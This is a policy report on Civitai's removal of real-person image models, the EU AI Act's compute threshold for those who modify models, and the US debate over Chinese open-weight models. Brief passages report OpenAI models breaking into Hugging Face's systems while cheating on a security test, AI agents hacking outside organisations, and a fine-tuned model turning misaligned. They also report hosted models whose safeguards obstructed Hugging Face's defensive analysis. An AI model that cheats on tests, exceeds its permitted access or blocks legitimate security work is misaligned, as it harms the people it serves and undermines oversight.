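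Most add-ons have nothing to do with real people, and many imitate a drawing style or a cartoon character. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 221,304 add-ons and 9,948 complete models on Civitai in January 2025. Of the add-ons, 33,804 (15.27%) were labeled as imitations of a real person.

Civitai encouraged people to make models that imitate real people. It had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, and users could tip them in Buzz, the site's virtual currency. Users could also post "bounties", paid requests for a particular model or picture. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 for models or pictures of real people. Of these, 289 were about women and 31 about men, and only 24 were openly sexual.

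### What the Oxford researchers counted

The best-known figures come from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study that collected the details of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". These 34,439 models were downloaded 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. People often round the figures to 35,000 models and 15 million downloads.

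The count depends on uploaders using the tag properly, but it is probably about right, since Wagner and Cetinic got nearly the same number using a different label. Tips for all these models totaled roughly $1,500, so few people can have made them for the tips. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one model, while one had uploaded 975.

Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Film and television actors were the largest group, followed by musicians, adult performers and internet personalities. These 100 models accounted for less than 10% of the downloads, so a review of only the most popular models would have missed most of the use. Some models depicted people who were barely known. More than 1,000 models had tags referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

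Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer image generator. About 2,080 imitated identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. Nearly 200 were on Hugging Face and the rest on Civitai. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent.

The study does not show how many people made sexual images with the models. For good ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures and relied on how uploaders described the models. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai's rules gave them a reason to be discreet.

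### A rule about pictures

Civitai already prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context". But the rule applied to pictures on the site, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that a model complied as long as its sample pictures did. An uploader could publish an add-on that imitated an actress, with a few clothed portraits as samples, and Civitai had no control over what people did with it on their own computers. A woman who objected could ask Civitai to remove her likeness, but she first had to discover that the model existed.

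Hugging Face's written policy was stricter. It banned content published without the consent of the people represented, and Hawkins and colleagues thought the models they found there probably broke this rule. But 404 Media read the policy in July 2025 and found nothing that expressly forbade models of real people, so an uploader could reasonably have been unsure whether such models were allowed.

Civitai also enforced its rules unevenly. In August 2024 it banned bounties for content depicting real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. A notice telling users to keep such work non-sexual appeared on 85.6% of the milder requests for real people but on 58.3% of the sexual ones. Civitai did better at keeping out models optimised for child abuse imagery. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload them, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed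 to produce photorealistic images of minors.

### The payment deadline

On 23 April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment processors. It banned depictions of self-harm and several kinds of sexual content. It also stopped letting creators earn money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported.

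This did not satisfy the processor. Civitai announced in May that it would stop taking card payments on the 23rd, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users would no longer be able to buy Buzz or start new memberships.

The day before the cut-off, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said that Civitai had to finish the removal that week. The ban covered sexual and non-sexual images of both private individuals and public figures. It also covered fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford.

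Civitai also cited the European Union's AI Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed that week. These laws probably made payment companies more nervous. But the American act deals with intimate images, which Civitai already prohibited, and did not require it to delete models that made other images of real people, such as Harrison Ford. The payment companies' demand better explains why the ban was so broad and so hurried.

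404 Media later put the number of deleted models at 50,000 or more. The Oxford count makes that figure plausible, since uploaders were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month by December 2024 and had not tagged all of them.

### Leaving Britain and splitting the site

Two months later, Civitai withdrew from the United Kingdom, blocking British visitors from the end of 24 July 2025. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, explains in *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) that the act imposes duties on foreign services with links to the country, such as a significant number of British users. In a notice to British visitors, quoted in the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, Civitai blamed the cost and difficulty of compliance, including biometric age checks, legal risk assessments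 and personal liability for staff.

Civitai's block on British users gave Ofcom less to supervise, but it did little for British people whose faces others had used in models, because Americans could still download whatever remained on the site. Britain was among the countries most often associated with the people Wagner and Cetinic identified in Civitai's models. Ofcom (2025) says it keeps services on a watchlist after they block British users.

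Britain has continued to press other services. In September 2026 Ofcom opened an enforcement programme focused on adult and messaging services. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom has approached 25 services it considers high risk. Several are adopting a system that recognises known intimate images, and several others have blocked British users, as Civitai did.

Civitai also reorganised its site around what payment companies would accept. In October 2025 it announced a separate version without adult content, where customers could pay by card again (Civitai, 2025). In April 2026 the main site became the safe-for-work version and adult material moved to a new site, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. A competitor's page, Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, says the adult site takes only cryptocurrency.

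The ban on models of real people seems to have survived these changes. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compared the policies of seven model-sharing sites, including Civitai and Hugging Face, and found that all seven prohibited or restricted such models.

### Where the deleted models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before removing them. Other users were already organising to save copies. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 copies that these users had uploaded to Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number of models Civitai deleted. Many had names such as "Test model", and a separate website recorded what each one really was.

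When Civitai announced the ban, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) predicted that it would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, at least for a time. But members of a Discord channel were still finding deleted models and reuploading them, so the 5,000 copies were not a final count. The original uploaders and anyone who downloaded the models may also still have the files.

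Evidence from 2026 suggests that models are now routinely copied between sites. Wang and colleagues studied image models advertised for harmful purposes on eight sites, including an archive that links to copies held elsewhere. They found 23,947 entries, counting different versions and copies separately, of which 40.76% were copies from another site. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change, a large batch of its models appeared in the archive. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

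Only 935 of the 23,947 entries imitated real people, far fewer than the Oxford researchers had found on Civitai alone. The ban probably explains much of the difference. But Wang and colleagues searched for models openly advertised for a harmful purpose, so their search would have missed a model that imitated an actress but was named "Test model".

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports a higher figure from a 4chan board where people request and exchange sexual deepfakes. Nearly all the explicit add-ons shared there came through one archive. Of the models users shared through it, 63.0% had at some point been deleted from their original site but were still available. People share links that work, so the sample leaves out any models that vanished completely, and the figure does not show what share of deleted models survive.

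*It Takes a Forum* (2026) also found a brief rise in tool sharing on 4chan in July and August 2025. The ban may have pushed some activity there, although the two-month delay makes the connection uncertain.

Hugging Face could make the copies harder to get. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. Software can also recognise exact copies easily by computing a fingerprint from a file's contents and comparing it with a list. 404 Media's reporter found the re-uploaded models using such a list from Wagner and Cetinic. If Civitai shared its own list, Hugging Face could block the same files under any name, though someone could evade the check by slightly altering a file.

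New models are harder to catch. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that platforms still rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions and sample images. Some tests can check whether an add-on imitates a named person, but moderators have to know whom to test for. They might test for a famous actress, but they are unlikely to think of an uploader's former classmate.

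### One photograph

The ban also protected private individuals less than celebrities. Hawkins and colleagues found that an add-on needed as few as 20 photographs of its subject, which are easy to find for an actress. Cui and colleagues report that newer tools can work from a single photograph, without an add-on for that person. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 24,105 sexual images and videos from the 4chan board and classified 55.8% as showing people who were not celebrities.

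That figure is approximate, because the classifier was right on only 88 of 100 test images. Earlier research had found far fewer private people, but much of it covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. Deleting every add-on for a named person would not affect these newer tools. Most of the pictures and videos came from open-weight models that already circulate widely.

### Laws on images and laws on models

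The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Because a model add-on contains numbers rather than images, on a plain reading the act does not cover someone who only shares the add-on, but it does apply once somebody publishes such an image made with it.

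Hawkins and colleagues report that Britain's Online Safety Act was criticised for covering only the distribution of deepfakes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it an offence to make, or ask someone else to make, an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent. Someone who creates such an image at home can therefore break the law without publishing it, but the police can act only if they find out about it.

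Child abuse imagery has prompted rules about the tools themselves. In February 2025 the British government proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors would not need to find an image that the accused had made with the tool, and the offence would cover private copies, which platforms can't police through their rules. In December 2025 ministers announced plans to ban "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people.

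A law like this depends on what someone designed the tool to do. The purpose is fairly clear for a model advertised as a way to undress people, but much less clear for an add-on that reproduces an actress's face, which one person might use for a film poster and another for pornography. If lawmakers banned only tools designed for sexual images, many of Civitai's old models would probably be legal. A ban on every unauthorised likeness would cover those models, but also satire.

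European law leaves a similar gap. The AI Act has transparency rules for deepfakes, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to have a procedure for reporting and removing illegal content. Neither law contains a general ban on models that imitate people. Australia's online safety regulator has come closer to regulating model uploads, through the terms it obtained from Hugging Face, but those terms concern child exploitation and pro-terror material.

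### Enforcement by payment companies

The payment companies achieved in a month what Civitai's own rules had not in years. They could stop customers from paying by card, which Civitai could not ignore for long because it had staff and servers to pay for. They did not have to prove that anyone had broken a law or find the people who made the models. In July 2025 a rival site, Tensor.Art, also restricted adult content and models of celebrities under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

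Civitai's ban helped the women depicted, because someone looking for a model of a particular actress could no longer find it by typing her name into the most popular site. Many casual users probably won't join a private group or learn to use an archive. Ghosh and colleagues were right to ask for follow-up research on whether Civitai enforces the ban, since *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some prohibited models remained accessible after the removals.

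But nobody outside these companies had a say in the standard. Civitai's announcement does not name the payment partners or quote their rules. It offers no appeal to satirists or to people who had made models of their own faces. Two of the re-uploaded models that 404 Media found depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might have good reasons to mock. The women whose likenesses prompted the criticism had no formal role in the decision either. Payment companies could use the same power against lawful content that embarrasses them, and they could relax their demands without telling anyone.

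Payment processors also have no power over a site that can manage without them. A free archive run by volunteers has no card payments to lose, and a site that takes cryptocurrency depends less on them. Wang and colleagues found that the main archive publishes no content policy.

Civitai says it is working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might let it bring back some models of real people. A public body could set that standard instead. It could require uploaders to show that the person agreed, allow exceptions for political satire, and give anyone who finds a model of themselves a quick and private way to have it removed. Civitai and Hugging Face would have strong reasons to comply, but the archive probably wouldn't, so the public body would also have to deal with the companies that store the archive's files.

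## The European Union's compute threshold for those who modify models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines. The rules apply to a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is large enough, which the Commission judges mainly by how much computing the change took. By that measure, Cursor became a provider when it made Composer 2, but a company that repeated Perplexity's work on R1 would not become one.

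### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify how large a modification has to be, so the Commission set out a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts any model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk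 to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models that took less computing as posing systemic risk.

Anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes this has happened when the modification used more than a third of the compute used for the original training. Modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it use a fallback value.

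| What the modifier knows about the original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| How much computing its training took, at least roughly | One third of that amount |
| Only that it poses systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Only that it is another general-purpose model | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The test is relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter on people who modify large models. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify at first, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

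This allowance does not cover the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, explains that any later changes a developer makes to its own model count as part of the same model's lifecycle. If DeepSeek retrained R1 to change its political answers, it would be the provider of the resulting model, however little training that took.

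Fine-tuning on a developer's servers is harder to classify. The Commission notes that control over the weights may help determine who made the change. OpenAI, which keeps the weights, might therefore be responsible for a customer's fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1.

### Two calculations

For a standard language model, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute: 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how the weights should change.

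Suppose a company downloads a model with 70 billion weights, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of its own.

- The original training took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴.
- The fine-tuning took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The threshold is fifty thousand times the compute the company used. The number of weights is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so to reach the threshold the company would have to train on a third as many tokens as the developer did, or 5 trillion. If the developer had kept its token count secret and the company couldn't estimate it, the fallback value would apply and about 79 billion tokens would be enough. That is still nearly 800 times what the company used, but it's odd that one company's duties can depend on whether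 another discloses its token count.

R1 1776 would also fall far short of the threshold. Even if Perplexity trained on all 40,000 of its prompts at 5,000 tokens each, the retraining would have taken about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, about a fortieth of the lowest fallback value. This estimate counts all 671 billion weights, which is too many because R1 uses only some of them for each token.

Cursor is at the other extreme. It said that a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, so Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the base model's. That is nine times the threshold of one third. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's share of the compute rose to 85%, putting it at 17 times the threshold.

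Cursor may not count computing the same way as the Commission. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is used to generate answers and score them, and for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only computing that contributes directly to changing the weights. But Cursor would still be over the threshold if it left out seven eighths of its figure.

To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider must also count the computing used to train any weights it started from. Composer 2 took four times as much computing as its base model, Kimi K2.5, so its total would exceed 10²⁵ operations if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ to train.

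The compute test measures some changes poorly. Compressing a model takes little or no training, yet it brought back refusals in R1 1776. And if one company adds 30% to a model's training compute and a second company then adds another 30%, neither crosses the threshold, even though together they have changed the model more than either could alone without becoming a provider.

### What a new provider has to do

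The Commission excludes models that can do only narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, from its definition of general-purpose models. Cursor might argue that Composer 2 is also excluded because it is a coding tool, but this would be difficult because the model follows instructions in ordinary language and was built on a general-purpose model.

As a provider, Cursor would need technical documentation for the AI Office, information for any companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. It could limit all of these to its own modification. It would also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

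It isn't clear that Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi from any of this. The technical documentation goes to the AI Office on request, and the public summary covers training data. The AI Office could have asked Cursor what Composer 2 was built on, which is more dependable than waiting for a developer to intercept the model's name, but the public might still not have found out.

These duties also don't include testing the model for flattery or political slant. The Act requires risk testing only for models with systemic risk. If the base model is one of these, a modifier who crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the new model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For other models, a modifier who crosses the threshold mainly has to complete paperwork.

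### The exemption for open models

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, charge nothing for the model, and let anyone use, change and share it. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences should meet the last condition. Cohere's non-commercial licence would not, and Kimi K3's probably wouldn't either, because it requires some larger businesses to get a separate agreement. But the Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't discriminate, so its definition of open source is looser than the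 Open Source Initiative's.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b seems to qualify. Its 2.1 million hours of training on H100 chips come to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well below 10²⁵, at the chip speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples. The total would be higher if OpenAI also used a lot of computing to generate private training data, because the Commission counts that computing too. A modifier would need about 700,000 hours on the same chips to become a provider.

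The EU therefore asks for less documentation on gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI can't withdraw, than it would on an equally capable model on OpenAI's own servers. The Commission reasons that publishing a model already makes it transparent. That reasoning is fair for the weights but not for the training process, which OpenAI has not published.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers of models with systemic risk can follow to show that they comply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the code recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

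### Developers outside the Union

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The developer who uploads the model is the provider, so a site such as Hugging Face does not take on a provider's duties for the models it hosts.

A developer can avoid these rules by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider, even if it hasn't changed any of the weights. It would have to document training it took no part in, which is a strong reason to choose a different model.

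The rules are hard to enforce against foreign developers such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. If a foreign developer's model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the developer may have no representative in Europe for the AI Office to contact. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but collecting the money is much easier from a company with customers or assets in the EU. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which might remove the official download page but not the copies people have saved.

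The Act also gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers R1, which came out in January 2025, but not gpt-oss, which came out three days after the cutoff.

### Amendments and first enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new bans and wider powers for the AI Office, but no change to the compute threshold for those who modify models. The Commission could change that threshold without a new law, because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines.

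The Commission's enforcement powers began the following week. They include evaluating models and restricting market access, as Stan (2026) described in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other people's models. The last channel could help a modifier who can't get information from the original developer.

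The best-known inquiries are about closed models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) explains that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still in testing. Resolving that dispute won't settle how the Commission treats those who modify models.

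Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers claim, including how much computing they used. This is relevant to modifiers because they calculate their own compute under the one-third test, and the guidelines allow an error of up to 30%. The allowance makes no difference to Cursor, but a company close to the threshold would have an obvious reason to choose a low estimate.

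### Rules that apply below the threshold

Most people who fine-tune a model will use far less compute than the threshold, yet they can still change the model's values substantially. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to praise Nazi ideology, and this took very little compute, which is what the Commission measures.

Other parts of the AI Act have no computing threshold and apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Suppose a small company fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b to screen job applications and sells the product in Europe. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so from 2 December 2027 the company will have to manage the product's risks, allow for human oversight and monitor the product after selling it. National authorities will be able to order corrections or a withdrawal. This is fairly close to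 continuing oversight, but it covers only the uses on the list.

If the company sold a general chatbot instead, it would have much less to do. The Act's transparency rules require it to make clear that users are talking to an AI and to mark generated content so that software can recognise it, but they would not stop the chatbot from flattering users. The law firm Cobalt notes that these rules began to apply on 2 August 2026 despite the delays elsewhere. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to add the marking.

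The July amendment also banned using AI systems to make child abuse imagery or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to a service that offers to undress people in photographs, however little training its model needed. It's less clear how the ban applies to someone who shares only an add-on file, such as those Civitai deleted, because a file of weights is not a complete AI system.

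The Act exempts free and open-source systems from most of its rules, but not from its bans, its transparency rules or its rules on high-risk uses. *Recital 109* of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also exempts people who develop or use models for non-professional or research purposes from the duties of model providers.

Those who modify models may also be liable under a new EU product liability directive, which treats software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then sells it can be liable for a defect as if they had made it, without proof of negligence. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, so it could apply if a fine-tuned health chatbot gave advice that injured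 someone. It wouldn't apply to a chatbot that merely gave one-sided answers about an election, or to free software supplied outside any business.

### Regulating modifiers by what they change

The most developed alternative comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) covers three approaches: regulating modifiers directly, making the original developer guard against harmful modifications, and relying on liability law and voluntary guidance.

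Williams and colleagues would begin with guidance and with duties for original developers, who are far fewer than those who modify models and have more money and expertise. A developer would have to consider how people might modify its model, work out which changes could make it too dangerous, and add safeguards where possible. They concede that many of these measures are impractical for open models.

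Governments would meanwhile track harm from modified models. If enough of it occurred despite the other measures, they could regulate some modifiers directly, using three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to the model's safeguards? If so, the modifier is covered.
3. Does the modifier have some other reason to think that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? Signs would include a warning from the original developer, a big improvement in a dangerous skill, or heavy use of computing.

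Covered modifiers would have to register, describing the change and their plans for the model. They would also have to show that the risk was acceptable, perhaps by adding safeguards or restricting who could use the model.

This is better aimed than the one-third test because it covers someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals with very little training. Training compute also isn't a good guide to capability. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

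It would still be hard to apply to open models. The second question would cover many of the people who removed refusals from models on Hugging Face, if the rules covered the base models. Some of them would be very hard to identify, and those with bad intentions are the least likely to register. The third question would miss a company whose model became misaligned by accident, since the company would have no reason to suspect a problem unless it tested for one. The answer for R1 1776 would depend on whether a regulator considered DeepSeek's political refusals a safeguard, and Chinese and EU regulators would probably disagree about that.

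### Other possible thresholds

A regulator could also replace computing with a different measure. The results vary considerably from case to case.

| Threshold | Composer 2 | R1 1776 | A hobbyist's refusal-removed model | A company's accidentally misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the original computing | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A large gain in capability | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
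| A large change in behaviour | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Covered if the tests find the problem |
| A large number of users | Probably covered | Depends on its popularity | Rarely covered | Depends on the product |

A capability threshold would suit cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the main worry is what a model can do. But people can change a model's values or remove its refusals without making it more capable. Perplexity advertised that R1 1776 reasoned as well as R1, which under a capability threshold would be a reason not to regulate the modification.

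A threshold based on behaviour comes closest to what a public concerned about values would want. A regulator could ask the base model and the modified model the same questions and measure how much their answers differ. If the base model is open-weight, anyone could repeat the comparison.

Useful fine-tuning also changes behaviour, so the regulator would have to decide which differences mattered. A model that has learned to answer in Estonian or write legal letters, for example, will differ greatly from its base model. The tests would also miss some harmful behaviour. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of questions, a test of 100 questions has a 13% chance of finding none. Misalignment that appears only in particular contexts would be even harder to find. Modifiers would also have to pay for the tests just to find out whether the rules applied to them.

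Counting users would be simpler for hosted products, and it would suit harms such as flattery or political slant. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider the number of users when it decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has a large reach if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Cursor would meet that figure if a fifth of its roughly 50,000 business customers were in the EU.

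A regulator could combine these measures by keeping the compute threshold for documentation and requiring behaviour tests from any company whose modified model reaches a large audience. A company with that many customers could afford to compare its model with the base model and publish the results, and the Commission could repeat the tests on the live product. The rule would do little about models that people download and run at home, because those models have no registered users to count.

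## Chinese open weights in the United States and the copies no one supervises

In July 2026, American officials considered stopping American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a blunter approach than the European Union's. By 20 November they had not done so, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. Airbnb was running its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and even a federal website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

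### The argument over a ban

The dispute flared up over Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in mid-July and promised to publish as open weights on the 27th. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that independent rankings placed it first, second or third among all models, depending on the test. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, that is, training its models on the output of American ones. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". Uren doubts that distillation explains everything and quotes an OpenAI strategist who thought it couldn't account for K3's performance.

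In April, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Their joint report in November compared these models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Small American carriers bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

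The comparison works better for tracing than for dependence. If Beijing banned exports of AI models, a company that had saved Kimi's weights could keep using them. There is still some reason to worry about dependence, because the company would miss later versions and Moonshot has already tightened its licence for K3. But saved weights can't be recalled, which makes them hard for American regulators to control and also prevents the Chinese government from taking them away from American users.

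Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to the law and security site Lawfare. The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, which Willison found surprising. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had put OpenAI on the opposing side.

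Hugging Face had just shown why an American company might want a Chinese model. In July, OpenAI models broke into its systems while trying to cheat on a security test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with AI, the safeguards on leading hosted models hindered the work because those models couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Uren reports that the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, and that no sensitive data left the company.

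Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever advocating a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and Airbnb's use of Qwen does not affect that danger. He also fears that someone will use a model for a cyberattack or biological attack. Open weights may increase this risk, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so they would ignore a ban.

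Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

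Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that greater scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Still, Amodei's argument against a ban is persuasive, partly because a ban would have shielded Anthropic from competition. The proposal for testing is weaker, and Amodei admits that testing would have to include China to be effective. DeepSeek has since adopted its own release limits, but it enforces them itself.

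A Tech Policy Press article called a ban a terrible idea but argued that open models should have to meet the same kind of risk-reduction requirements as closed ones.

### What the government did instead

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with certain goods and technology without a licence. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, the administration had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

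Listing may not achieve much anyway. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a published file sends it nothing. Z.AI's parent, Zhipu, was already on the list when Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) nevertheless describes listing as a way to block American access to a company's technology. A cautious legal department might still tell staff to avoid a listed company's models.

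In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed a milder plan, which would make American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, in the hope that embarrassment would discourage them. It was unclear whether the plan would go ahead. Such a rule would have required Cursor to acknowledge Kimi when it launched Composer 2, which would have been an improvement. But users can learn little about a model's behaviour from a notice that it is Chinese, especially if a company has retrained it. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, told the news agency that it had "substantially retrained" its copy of Qwen for safety, accuracy and neutrality.

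### Where a rule can still take hold

In June the American government showed how much power it has over hosted models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order came in a single letter, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered its legal basis plausible. The government later removed the controls, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

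A letter to Moonshot couldn't have the same effect on Kimi K2.5, because Moonshot can't disable other people's copies. Khawam argued in Lawfare in September that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. An export control on the model itself also fits poorly here, because it governs technology leaving the United States and Chinese weights are coming in.

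Other companies and institutions still have some control over how people obtain or run these models.

| Point of control | What it can see | What it can stop | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Uploaders, files and download counts | Further downloads from their own pages | Foreign sites, renamed copies and direct file sharing |
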